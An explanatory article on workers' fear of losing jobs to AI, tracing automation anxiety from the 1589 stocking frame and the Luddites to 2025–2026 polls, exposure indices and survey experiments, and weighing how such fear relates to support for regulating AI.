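# Fear of losing work to AI and how it shapes public attitudes toward AI development

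## Earlier fears of automation and the terms used to study them

Fear of losing work to artificial intelligence (AI) is the worry that computer systems will take over tasks people are now paid to do, leaving some of them with a worse job or none. Many people in the United States and Europe have this worry, and many also want governments to slow AI down or regulate it. Fear of job loss may lead people to want these limits, but someone can fear for their job and still like using AI, and someone else can want strict rules because of privacy or fake videos rather than work. Testing for a link therefore requires terms that distinguish job fears from other attitudes toward AI. It also requires some history, because people feared losing work to machines long before there were computers.

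### From the stocking frame to the chatbot

In 1589 the English inventor William Lee built a machine that knitted stockings and asked Elizabeth I for a patent. She refused, saying it would take work away from her poor subjects and make them beggars. Frey and Osborne (2013) retell the story in *The Future of Employment* and suspect that the Queen was passing on the hosiers' guilds' fear that the machine would make their members' skills obsolete.

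Knitting frames spread anyway, and two centuries later the Luddites smashed them along with other machines. The Luddites were English textile workers who took their name from a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. Their protests began in Nottinghamshire in 1811 and reached Yorkshire and Lancashire the next year. People mostly remember the machine-breaking, but The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* recounts that the Luddites also wrote petitions and held public protests. The government sent troops and made machine-breaking a capital crime, and in January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York.

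Records suggest that the Luddites, at least in Nottinghamshire, had a narrower grievance than the dislike of new technology that "Luddite" now implies. In a letter of February 1812, included in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*, a magistrate wrote that in many places a fifth of the frame workers had been out of work before the trouble started. Some hosiers (stocking merchants) used this to give out work at reduced prices, and undersold those who paid the full rate. The frame-breakers targeted the under-payers' frames, and also wider frames that sped up the work. The magistrate thought resentment over pay was the main motive, but it wasn't the only one. A reward poster from the same period describes an attack on five frames that were all working at full price, and in Yorkshire the complaint was more directly that machines put people out of work.

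The economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the term "technological unemployment" in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), defining it as unemployment that arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He called this "a temporary phase of maladjustment" and predicted that living standards in advanced countries would rise four- to eightfold within a century. He thought work might shrink to fifteen hours a week, but he worried about whether people would know what to do with themselves, since they had been trained "to strive and not to enjoy". So even though he was optimistic, he treated a job as more than a source of income.

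The debate of the 2010s was about robots, driverless cars and software that learns from data. Its best-known estimate came from Frey and Osborne's 2013 paper, which put about 47% of US employment at risk of automation by computer. They assessed 702 occupations and found the highest risk in jobs with low pay and low educational requirements. Journalists, software engineers and art directors looked safe, because Frey and Osborne expected computers to remain unable to match human creativity and social intelligence.

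Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, upset that ranking. Ten years on, Frey and Osborne asked in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* whether they had underestimated how much machines could soon do. They still saw limits in areas such as face-to-face trust and real originality, and suspected that language models might be close to the limit of their abilities, a forecast that has not held up. Given this record, people should be careful about telling workers that their fear is misplaced because experts consider their jobs safe.

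The new ranking is nearly the reverse. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a study of job postings, gives high scores to writing, content creation and digital work, and places dishwashers and carpenters' helpers near the bottom. The index used in *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), which covers European workplaces, ranks information technology staff first, followed by legal, social and cultural professionals. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compared US workers in the most exposed quarter of jobs with workers in jobs where it saw almost no use of Claude. The exposed group earned 47% more on average, and 17.4% of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the other group.

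### The lump-of-labour argument and its limit

Economists usually reply to fears of mass unemployment that the amount of work in an economy is not fixed. They call the belief that it is fixed the lump-of-labour fallacy. According to *As Common as Ditchwater*, a post on the economics blog Angry Bear, David F. Schloss came up with the "theory of the Lump of Labour" in an 1891 article on piece-work. The phrase "lump o' labour" had already appeared in an 1843 novel. Workers may never have held this belief. Sandwichman (2017), a pseudonymous writer on the same blog, calls it "a theory that never was" in *If There Is Any Such Thing*.

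According to this reply, when a machine lets a firm make the same goods with fewer people, the savings turn into lower prices, higher profits or higher wages. People spend that money on other things, which creates work producing them. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, applies this argument to AI in *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Out to Be a Dream Killer?* (2026) and expects most of the new jobs to appear in existing occupations, such as personal training. Fortune (2026) reported that David George of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had also used the argument to call the "AI job apocalypse" a "complete fantasy".

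In a handbill addressed to Manchester weavers in March 1812, a writer signing as "An Old Weaver" argued that cheaper thread makes cloth cheaper, so more people buy cloth and more spinners find work. The writer conceded that "here and there one man has less employment", and asked what right those few had to complain.

In 1917, the American economist Robert F. Hoxie accepted that the classical position was valid for society as a whole and in the long run, but added that for the workers concerned "there is no society as a whole". *Hoxie on “Fixed Group Demand Theory” (the “lump of labor”)* (2017) reprints the passage.

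Good evidence supports him on both counts. Between 1920 and 1940 the US telephone company AT&T replaced most of its switchboard operators with dialling equipment, one city at a time. Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used this staggered timing to compare cities before and after the switch. The number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80%, but the employment rate of young women who came of working age later did not fall, because secretarial and restaurant work grew. Ten years after the equipment arrived, however, women who had been operators at the time were less likely to have a job than similar women elsewhere, and those who did work were more often in lower-paying occupations.

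Losses of this kind are also large outside the telephone exchange. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2017) found that workers in Washington State who lost their jobs in the Great Recession earned 16% less than comparable workers five years later. An older study, *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, estimates a long-term annual earnings loss of 25% for people with long service at distressed firms. Recessions and failing companies caused many of these layoffs, so the figures measure the cost of job loss in general. Technology does seem to increase that cost. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change, because the old occupation now requires new skills and people who lack them move to one that pays less.

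The lump-of-labour argument is a reply to the claim that total employment will fall, so a worker who fears for their own job is not necessarily committing a fallacy.

Even that reply is less secure for AI than for looms, since it assumes that people rather than AI will still do the newly demanded work. Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026) describes economists taking the threat more seriously than they used to. Actual job losses are harder to find. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers highly exposed to AI up to early 2026, but it did find tentative signs of slower hiring of people aged 22 to 25. A review by Brookings, a Washington research institute, judged the evidence on current effects inconclusive.

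### Terms

AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do, or that researchers observe it doing. The usual measure comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes at the same quality, 0.5 if that would need extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks. For example, if a hypothetical office worker spends 40% of their time on tasks that score 1, 30% on tasks that score 0.5 and 30% on tasks that score 0, the job's time-weighted exposure is 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55.

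The 0.5 is a convention. The same job would score 0.40 if the researchers had chosen 0, and 0.70 if they had chosen 1. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, show that this choice determines whether their own index counts more or fewer exposed workers than the 2023 benchmark, and argue that no data can settle which value to use. Theoretical and observed exposure also differ a great deal. In computer and mathematical occupations, Anthropic put theoretical exposure at 94% and observed exposure, based on use of its own models, at 33%.

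A job's exposure, whether high or low, does not establish whether the job will disappear. Frey and Osborne point out that lamplighters are gone even though nobody ever built a robot to climb lampposts. Engineers redesigned the lighting instead, and a count of automatable tasks would not have captured that change.

The remaining terms mostly concern what people believe and want. The examples are invented.

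| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Personal job fear | A person's belief or worry that AI will cost them their own job | A translator expects her agency to replace her with software |
| Societal job fear | A person's belief or worry that AI will reduce jobs in the country or economy as a whole | A plumber feels safe himself but expects mass layoffs in offices |
| Perceived job-loss probability | The chance, from 0 to 100%, that a worker gives to losing their job within a stated period | "20% within five years" |
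| Expected economic status | Where a person thinks they will stand in income, security and rank once AI has spread | An accountant expects to keep a job, but a junior one checking software output |
| Housing security | How sure a household is that it can keep paying for its home if its income falls | A couple with a large mortgage and one month's savings has little |
| Restrictive policy | A measure that limits or slows AI or automation | A rule that every lorry must carry a human driver |
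| Compensating policy | A measure that supports people who lose income | Longer unemployment benefits |
| Adaptive policy | A measure that helps workers change jobs or skills | Free retraining for call-centre staff |
| Salience | How much an issue weighs with people when they vote or act, as distinct from what they say when asked | A voter who favours AI rules but chooses a candidate over petrol prices gives AI low salience |

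Of the three kinds of policy on AI and jobs, only restrictive policy is meant to hold the technology back, so someone who asks for better unemployment benefits may be quite content for AI development to continue.

### From exposure to action

If job fear does shape what people want done about AI, the influence has to pass through several steps:

1. AI can do part of a person's work, or the person has seen it replace someone.
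2. The person comes to believe that their own job is at risk.
3. They expect to lose something that matters, such as income, rank or a home.
4. They take a dimmer view of AI itself.
5. They favour some policy in response.
6. They act, by voting, signing a petition or going on strike.

Each link can fail while the others hold. A programmer may watch AI write code and conclude that she will be busier than ever. A man who is sure his job will go may not worry because he is retiring next spring. Someone who expects to lose a great deal may blame the employer and have nothing against the technology, which is roughly how the Nottingham magistrate read the frame-breakers. People in distress may also blame something else. In May 1808, after Parliament rejected a minimum wage for weavers, the weavers of Royton in Lancashire issued a handbill that blamed their hardship on the war with France. They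 asked for peace and refused to take part in "any illegal measure".

Dislike of AI, or of the companies that sell it, may also make people more likely to believe that it will destroy jobs. A table of survey answers looks the same whether fear causes dislike or the reverse.

### Polls, interviews and survey experiments

Pollsters ask a large sample of people the same questions, ideally a sample that resembles the whole population. The results can show how many people hold a view and which views go together. If 70% of worried workers want regulation and only 50% of other workers do, worry and support for regulation are correlated, but age, politics or general pessimism could explain both. Pollsters can adjust only for the differences they measured.

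In an interview study, researchers talk at length with a small number of people, often a few dozen from one occupation. Interviews are better than polls for learning how someone who saw a chatbot at work came to worry about paying the rent, and they turn up reasons that pollsters did not think to list. They cannot show how common those reasons are, and people are sometimes wrong about why they hold their views.

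A survey experiment gives different information to randomly chosen groups of respondents and compares their answers. Suppose 2,000 people take part, and a random half first read a forecast of heavy job losses from AI. Because the split is random, the two halves should be roughly alike in age, politics and temperament. If 58% of the readers then favour a restrictive policy and 50% of the others do, the forecast is the likely cause of the 8-point gap.

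The experiment isolates the effect of the forecast, which is not quite the same as the effect of fear. Readers may also have become angry with technology companies, and that anger could have changed their opinions. Researchers therefore check whether the text made people more worried about jobs. If it didn't, an unchanged opinion on policy is little evidence of whether worry matters. People also answer minutes after reading, and answering requires no sacrifice, so a gap of this size may not last until an election or lead anyone to strike.

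## How many people fear that AI will take jobs

In June 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,533 Americans who had a job or wanted one (*Groundwork Collaborative Survey*, 2026). Among those with a job, 6% said AI would replace it. In the whole sample, 67% said AI would make working life in the US economy worse, by eliminating jobs and putting workers under more pressure. A journalist could therefore use the poll for a story about widespread dread or one about how few workers feel threatened.

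Ipsos also offered very different sets of answers to the two questions. The question about people's own jobs had five answers, and only one was that AI would replace them. Another 24% of workers chose answers in which AI leaves their job in place but makes it harder or less satisfying. The question about the economy had only two answers, and the pessimistic one combined lost jobs with heavier workloads, so a person who expects overwork but few layoffs may well have chosen it. Other polls from 2025 and 2026 found levels of fear about jobs from about 10% to 79%, and much of that spread comes from wording choices like these.

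### Whose job?

The highest numbers come from questions about the whole country. Between 22 and 28 June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults whether AI would lead to more jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, lead to fewer, or make little difference. 71% expected fewer jobs, up from 64% in August 2024, and only 5% expected more (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Bentley University and the polling company Gallup ask about the next ten years instead, and 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs, up from 73% in 2025 (Gallup, 2026, *Americans Cool Toward AI*).

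These questions measure what people expect, and some may not be worried by it. But a question about worry can produce a similar number. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% were concerned that AI would be "putting too many people out of work permanently" (Reuters, 2025).

The share is lower when the question is about people's own households. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports on a later Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 US adults, which ended on 8 June 2026. In that poll, 53% worried that they or someone they live with could lose a job to AI, 37% did not, and 10% were unsure or gave no answer. The Daily Caller News Foundation's headline for this result, *Half Of Americans Now Afraid They'll Lose Their Jobs To AI*, makes a different claim, because the 53% includes people who worry only about someone else in their household, such as a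 retired woman worried about her son's job.

The share of people who report worry can be much higher when a survey asks about their household than when it asks only about their own job. Suppose 30% of workers worry about their own job. In a home with two workers whose worries are independent, the chance that at least one worries is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. Real couples probably have similar worries, which would lower that figure, and many households have only one worker or none. Still, when a household figure is about 50%, the personal figure could be much lower.

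The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston added questions about AI to a national survey of about 1,300 heads of household in December 2024 and again in December 2025 (Bracha, Hagler and Tang 2026, *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*). Workers rated, from 1 to 5, how much they shared the worry that they would lose their job to AI. The share answering 4 or 5 rose from 5% in 2024 to just over 10% in 2025. In the 2025 survey, 60% of workers expected AI to cause layoffs or shrink the workforce in their industry. So at least about half of workers expected layoffs or a smaller workforce in their industry without being especially worried about their own job.

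British workers were more worried about their own jobs, but they too were more likely to worry about the wider economy. For King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the polling company Opinium surveyed 2,000 UK adults, including 1,215 workers, from 16 to 22 April. Of the workers, 38% were worried about AI replacing their own job and 55% were not, while 69% were worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI.

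Losing a job to AI is much rarer than any of these fears. Between 30 July and 4 August 2026, YouGov surveyed 1,250 US workers for Jeff Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross in Massachusetts. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, Dixon reports in *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?*. Around 6% said they had landed a kind of job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion or advancement. Dixon, who identifies as an AI pessimist, was surprised that so few had lost jobs. The 3% probably understates how many people AI has put out of work, because all the respondents had jobs when they answered. It also leaves out people whom firms never hired because of AI, and workers often can't tell whether AI was the reason they lost a job.

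| Survey | Date | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon (Holy Cross/YouGov) | July–August 2026 | 1,250 US workers | Having lost a job to AI since 2023 | About 3% yes |
| Ipsos | June 2026 | 1,309 employed Americans | Effect of AI on own job, five options | 6% "AI will replace my job" |
| Bracha and colleagues (Boston Fed) | December 2025 | US workers | Worry about losing own job to AI | Just over 10% |
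| King's College London | April 2026 | 1,215 UK workers | Worry about AI replacing own job | 38% |
| Reuters (with Ipsos) | June 2026 | 4,531 US adults | Worry about job loss for self or household | 53% |
| Bracha and colleagues (Boston Fed) | December 2025 | US workers | Layoffs or fewer workers in own industry | 60% expect them |
| King's College London | April 2026 | 1,215 UK workers | Worry about economic impact of AI job losses | 69% |
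| Pew Research Center | June 2026 | 3,488 US adults | Number of US jobs over 20 years | 71% expect fewer |
| Gallup (with Bentley University) | 2026 | US adults | Number of US jobs over 10 years | 79% expect fewer |

### Period, cut-off and base

Even when polls ask only about people's own jobs, the American figures range from 6% in the Ipsos poll to about half in S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026). The 6% in the Ipsos poll said that AI "will" replace their job, whereas S&P Global asked internet users whether they agreed that it "might". A worker who puts the chance at one in four can reject "will" and accept "might" without contradicting themselves.

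Asking for a percentage avoids this problem, but the average doesn't show how widespread the fear is. An average perceived job-loss probability of 20% could mean that every worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job, or that one in five is certain of it and the rest see no risk.

People should be more likely to expect job losses over a longer period, and within a single survey they are. When King's College London asked the British public about AI's main effect on jobs, 32% said it was replacing workers now and 47% said it would be doing so in five years. Other differences between surveys can hide this pattern. Gallup's question about the next ten years produced a higher figure than Pew's question about the next twenty, perhaps partly because Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, which 14% chose. Among those who gave Pew a view, about 83% expected fewer jobs.

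Pollsters also have to decide how strong an answer must be to count as fear. Gallup asks employees how likely it is that technology will eliminate their job within five years. Fortune (2026) reports that 18% answered "very" or "somewhat" likely, up from 15% in 2025. According to Gallup, only about 3% to 4% have said "very likely" in most rounds since 2023. The question covers robots and automation as well as AI, so the 18% may include workers who did not have AI in mind. King's College London's 38% likewise falls to 16% if only the "very worried" count. The Boston Fed's 10% would have been higher if the researchers had included people who answered 3. Their broader measure, which added workers who worried about lower wages or were looking for work elsewhere because they could not adapt to AI, gave 18%.

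The percentage depends as much on who is counted as on the cut-off. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 US adults in February and March, 29% were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. But 30% of the sample were not working, so the share among those with a job is 29 out of 70, or about 41%.

Including people without jobs in the percentages can even reverse a comparison. Among all adults in the Annenberg survey, 31% of heavy AI users were worried about their work, compared with 26% of people who never used AI. But 43% of the non-users had no job, compared with 26% of the heavy users. Among workers only, the figures are roughly 42% for heavy users and 46% for non-users, a difference too small to mean much with 195 non-users in the sample.

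### Why people are gloomier about other people's jobs

Part of the gap between personal and societal job fear exists because AI can reduce the number of jobs while most people keep theirs. If everyone knew that AI would eliminate one job in ten over the next decade, they would all tell a pollster that there will be fewer jobs, and nine in ten would be right to think they'll keep theirs. Pew's question sets no minimum size for the loss, so someone who expects 1% fewer jobs gives the same answer as someone who expects half of them to go. A firm can also cut jobs without laying anyone off, by not replacing people who leave.

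A poll in which 71% expect fewer jobs and 10% fear for their own does not prove that people are fooling themselves. A better test would ask workers for two probabilities, one for losing their own job and one for the typical job like it. If the answers averaged 10% for their own job and 40% for the typical one, many of them would have to be wrong. None of the surveys in the table did this.

A difference between worry and expectation can't explain the whole gap either. King's College London asked the same workers to rate both worries on the same scale, and 38% were worried about their own job while 69% were worried about "the economic impact of job losses caused by AI". But the second question is worded as if the losses will happen, so someone who thinks they are unlikely may still say that such losses would be worrying.

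Some of this may be wishful thinking. Bracha and colleagues found that 65% of workers in trade, manufacturing and transport expected layoffs or fewer jobs in their industry, but only 3% were concerned about their own jobs. If the layoffs came, they would probably hit more than a few of the workers who now feel safe. People may think the same way about AI's effects outside work. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), 60% thought AI had harmed other people's ability to think, and 27% thought it had harmed their own. Here too, a person could be right that AI has harmed some people's thinking but not their own.

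People also know more about their own jobs than about other people's. A bookkeeper knows which parts of her week involve calming an angry client or finding a missing receipt, and she probably knows nobody who has lost a job to AI. What she knows about other occupations comes largely from the news. She may therefore overrate the threat to others or underrate the threat to herself, and the polls don't show which. The British public's median guess was that 35% of UK workers are in jobs AI could perform or enhance, half the International Monetary Fund's estimate of 70%, so the public there does not seem to exaggerate AI's reach.

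Managers show the same gap, even though they decide whom to hire. In the King's College London survey of 506 UK employers, 63% were worried about the economic impact of AI job losses and 45% about AI replacing jobs in their own organisation, while 22% said they had already cut roles or reduced hiring because of AI. Reduced hiring mostly affects people who are still looking for work, so it could help explain how a threat to jobs can grow while most people in work feel safe.

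Because the gap is so large, researchers studying attitudes to AI need to ask people separately about fear for their own jobs and fear for jobs nationally. Someone who expects fewer jobs in the country may feel quite secure in their own but want AI regulated out of concern for their children or for strangers. Researchers who ask only about the country would miss that sense of security.

### Who became more worried

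Americans have recently grown more fearful both that AI will reduce jobs overall and that it will take their own. In polls by Quinnipiac University (2026), the share of adults who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share of employed people concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%, as TechSpot reported. Gallup's longer series shows a smaller rise. The share expecting fewer jobs dipped from 75% to 73% in 2025 and then rose to 79%, so part of the increase reversed the earlier dip.

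Adults under 30 changed their minds the most. In 2024 they were less likely than people aged 30 to 64 to expect AI to reduce jobs, but by 2026 they were about as likely to. Gallup found a similar change among 18- to 29-year-olds. In a single year, the share who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75%, while the share who expected it to increase jobs fell from 14% to 5%. Among people aged 45 to 59, the share who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 75% to 84%.

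The Pew results by age let readers compare expectations about jobs with feelings about AI in general. All figures are percentages of US adults.

| Age | Expect fewer US jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer US jobs, 2026 | More concerned than excited about AI, 2024 | More concerned than excited about AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61 | 73 | 39 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 66 | 74 | 47 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 69 | 72 | 56 | 47 |
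| 65 and over | 58 | 63 | 59 | 59 |
| All adults | 64 | 71 | 51 | 52 |

Among the youngest adults, general concern about AI and the expectation of job losses rose together, as one would expect if job fear were turning them against AI. Among people aged 50 to 64, general concern fell by nine points while the expectation of job losses rose by three, too small a change to be sure of in one age group. For the country as a whole, the expectation of job losses rose by seven points and general concern barely moved. Growing familiarity with AI may have offset the effect of job fear among older people, but the trends show that people can become more pessimistic about jobs without becoming more concerned about AI.

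Young adults are also more pessimistic about jobs in the country as a whole than about their own. In the Annenberg survey of June and July 2026, 69% of under-30s expected AI to have a negative effect on employment over ten years, the highest share of any age group. But in the survey a few months earlier, about a third of workers under 30 feared for their own job or hours, compared with nearly half of workers aged 30 to 49.

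In the Boston Fed study, workers' fear for their own jobs rose in nearly all industries, age groups and levels of education during 2025. It was highest in consumer services (23%), leisure services (21%) and firm services (15%), and lowest in educational services (2%). Many workers in the three industries where fear was highest also expected AI to create new positions there (37% in consumer services, 55% in leisure services and 54% in firm services). Among people with doctorates, fear for their own job rose from zero to 14%. A survey of 1,300 households can include only a few people with doctorates, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but worry was also higher among the more educated in Britain, where King's College London found that 45% of graduate workers feared for their own job, compared with 34% of non-graduates.

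In the June Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Democrats worried about job loss in their household, compared with 47% of Republicans. Education probably isn't the main reason for this gap. More Democrats have college degrees, and graduates' office jobs are more exposed to AI, but worry in the poll was fairly even across education levels. Political distrust of AI companies or the government may lead more people to say they fear for their jobs.

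### Other countries

The broadest international survey is the Ipsos AI Monitor, which covers 32 countries. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to be excited about products that use AI and to see more benefits than drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous. Worldwide, nearly as many people were excited as nervous, and people were often both. Attitudes had changed little since a jump between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT first appeared.

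Fear of losing one's own job to AI also seems to have been fairly stable across these countries. Ipsos (2024) found that 36% expected AI to replace their job in the coming years, while 37% thought it would make their job better and 16% thought it would make it worse. More recently, Ipsos reported that more than one in three people at every income level were worried that AI would replace them within five years, although people on higher incomes were the least nervous about AI overall. Younger people were more likely to expect AI to replace their job, and those under 35 were both the most nervous and the most excited about AI.

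S&P Global found that about two-thirds of internet users in India and South Korea thought AI might replace their jobs, compared with about half in the United States and China. Yet enthusiasm for AI is generally higher in Asia than in North America, so widespread fear of job loss does not always come with dislike of AI. Comparing countries is a weak test of whether the two are linked, because internet users in India do not represent the whole population and national averages could hide a strong link among individuals. Many people in these countries may also see AI as a way to a better job, and so accept the risk to their current one.

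## How workers come to believe that AI threatens their own job

Only about 3% of the US workers in Dixon's 2026 survey said they had lost a job to AI. About as many were unsure, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Most people who fear losing their job to AI must therefore base that fear on something other than having already lost one to it. They may do work that AI can plainly do, or have noticed how capable it is when using it. They may also have seen colleagues lose their jobs, or heard employers and journalists predict that their kind of work will disappear.

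### A one-in-five chance

*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of about 25,100 people in the United States, conducted in six quarterly waves between December 2024 and March 2026. Workers were asked how likely they thought they were, from 0 to 100%, to lose their job to generative AI in the next two years. The average answer was 20% overall, 25% among those who used AI at work and 18% among those who did not.

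Far fewer than 25,100 people answered this question. The researchers left it out of the first wave, and in the next four they asked only people who used generative AI for work. In March 2026, they extended it to all respondents who had heard of generative AI. The 18% for non-users and any average for all workers therefore come from that wave alone.

Many workers saw almost no risk. Among non-users, 53% put the chance below 5%. Among users, 40% put it below 5% and 10% put it above 50%. Because the answers varied so much, an average of 20% is compatible with the Boston Fed's finding that only about one worker in ten was seriously worried.

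The 20% is easier to compare with other risks as a yearly figure. A worker with a 20% chance of losing their job within two years has an 80% chance of keeping it. If the risk is the same in both years, the chance of keeping the job for one year is √0.80, or about 0.894, so the yearly risk is about 10.6%. A worker who expects AI to improve quickly would place more of the risk in the second year.

Hartley and colleagues compare the fear of AI with the risk of losing a job for any reason, but they use different baselines in different passages. In the table, the two-year figures for the first three baselines are based on a constant risk.

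| Risk | Over one year | Over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk from AI | 10.6% | 20% |
| Perceived risk from any cause (introduction) | 16–18% | 29–33% |
| Perceived risk from any cause in 2024 (main text) | 13% | 24% |
| Actual job loss from any cause (main text) | 16% | 29% |
| Actual job loss from any cause (conclusion) | not given | slightly under 20% |

The last two rows can both be right only if the same people keep losing their jobs, which would make the two-year rate much lower than 29%. Measured against the perceived baselines, AI would account for between 60% and 80% of the job risk that workers perceive.

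That share is hard to believe. If workers put their yearly risk of job loss from all causes at 13%, and AI makes up 10.6 points of it, only 2.4 points are left for recessions, closures, dismissals and everything else. The figures come from different surveys and years, and people may give a cause more weight when a question names it. The 20% is therefore more useful for comparing groups of workers than for measuring how likely they think job loss is.

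### Exposure and use at work

Workers in more exposed occupations put the risk to their jobs at 21% on average, compared with 16% for those in less exposed ones. People seem to have some sense of whether AI can do their work, but the gap is small, and even the less exposed group saw a considerable risk.

People who used AI more at work also thought they were more likely to lose their job, by 3.2 percentage points for every ten extra hours a week. This estimate compares people in the same broad occupational group and adjusts for age, gender, race and education. The median user spent five hours a week with AI, so ten extra hours would triple a typical user's time.

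Hartley and colleagues then divided users at the median level of fear and compared what the two halves used AI for.

| Task | Share of more fearful users | Share of less fearful users |
|---|---|---|
| Technology design | 18.9% | 12.9% |
| Speaking | 13.4% | 8.7% |
| Equipment maintenance | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| Mathematics | 14.3% | 10.1% |
| Programming | 16.9% | 12.8% |
| Critical thinking | 22.6% | 23.9% |
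| Learning strategies | 17.3% | 21.3% |
| Writing | 33.9% | 48.5% |

Workers may learn from using AI whether it could replace them. A programmer who watches it write working code sees it do the core of the job, while someone who uses it to draft emails sees it save time on a side task.

This is plausible for programming, but the survey did not measure how central each task was to a person's job, and writing matters much more in some jobs than in others. Secretaries were among the heaviest users of AI for writing, and those who used AI put their risk at 28%, slightly above the 26% for software developers. Lawyers also used it heavily for writing but put their risk at only 11%. The figure for secretaries is rough because the survey included only 26 of them. Still, people who use AI for writing may be less afraid because many of them have secure jobs.

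Experience with AI at work can't be the main source of the fear. People who did not use AI at work still saw an 18% risk, only seven points lower than users did. Even if using AI caused that whole difference, it would not explain most of the users' fear.

### What Claude users said

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) analysed open-ended answers from 80,508 Claude users. About a fifth expressed concern about economic displacement. One software engineer was "pretty much 24/7 concerned" about eventually losing their job to AI.

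The researchers compared these worries with each occupation's observed exposure to AI, based on use of Claude. For every ten-point rise in exposure, the share of people who said AI was replacing their role, or soon would, rose by 1.3 points. People in the most exposed quarter mentioned this threat three times as often as people in the least exposed quarter.

Fear had a U-shaped relation to how much AI changed the speed of people's work. Among people whose work AI had left unchanged or made faster, those who reported larger speedups were more likely to feel threatened. But people whom AI had slowed down were also more worried. Some artists and writers in this group found AI too rigid to help with their own work but still expected it to make work harder to find, presumably because their income depends on whether clients will accept what AI produces.

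People early in their careers were much more likely than senior workers to express concern about displacement. They were also less likely to say they benefited personally from AI (60%, compared with 80% of senior workers). This pattern may not hold for workers in general, because workers under 30 in the Annenberg survey were less worried about their own jobs than those aged 30 to 49.

Everyone in the sample had a personal Claude account and chose to take part, so there were no non-users to compare them with. Anthropic used Claude to infer people's occupation, career stage, speedup and sense of threat from whatever they happened to mention, rather than asking them directly how likely they were to lose their job. Claude could infer career stage for only about half of them. People who wrote more about work gave Claude more chances to detect both a speedup and a worry, which alone could make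 the two appear related. The 1.3 points can't be compared with Hartley's 3.2, because the first is a change in how many people mention a threat and the second is a change in the probability people give.

### An experiment with ChatGPT

Using AI may make workers more afraid for their jobs because they see what it can do, but workers may also use AI more because they are afraid of falling behind. To measure the effect of using AI, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) ran an experiment in Britain in July 2023, reported in *Rage Against the Machine*. They recruited 1,041 working-age adults with ChatGPT accounts and gave them three tasks: improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answer questions about a complex text. They randomly assigned 504 people to a group encouraged to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to use it. The survey took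 about 28 minutes, and the best performers in each group earned a bonus.

Contrary to the researchers' prediction, using ChatGPT did not make people more afraid for their jobs or more negative about AI. People in the ChatGPT group were no more likely to expect that technology would replace them within five years, or that they would lose their job to someone with better technical skills. They were 5 to 8 points more likely to see AI as beneficial, for people like them and in general. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it.

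Even so, the ChatGPT group wanted the government to do more for workers. Support rose clearly for state-provided training, which helps workers adapt. It also rose for unemployment benefits and a guaranteed job, but these effects were only marginally significant. The group also placed themselves further to the left politically. Haslberger and colleagues conclude that people may support such policies out of concern for others who could lose out, even when they expect to benefit from AI themselves.

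They proposed that explanation as an alternative to the one they had registered before the experiment, and some of the results fit the alternative poorly. When asked to write about what mattered most in dealing with AI's effects on work, the ChatGPT group wrote slightly less about job losses and help for workers, and slightly more about the limitations of AI. The increase in support for training came entirely from men. Men also became more supportive of unemployment benefits, while women became less supportive by about the same amount, and average support rose because the sample had more men than women. Still, the experiment shows that support for helping workers can rise, while support for restricting AI falls, without people becoming more afraid for their own jobs.

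The averages may also hide an increase in fear among some people. Among people without a degree, 6% of the control group expected to lose their job to someone with better technical skills, compared with 14% of the ChatGPT group. Among graduates, the shares were 11% and 8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers compared several subgroups, so a large difference in one of them is weak evidence. Still, it would make sense for people who feel less sure of their skills to see a new tool as an advantage for somebody else.

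### Half an hour and ten hours a week

Heavier users of AI in the United States were more afraid of losing their jobs to it, but using ChatGPT did not make people in Britain more afraid. This could be because heavy users differ from light users in ways that Hartley and colleagues did not measure. For example, their broad occupational groups put web developers together with network administrators, who may face quite different risks. An employer who plans to cut staff may also push the remaining workers to use AI, and workers who already feel threatened may practise with it to try to keep their jobs.

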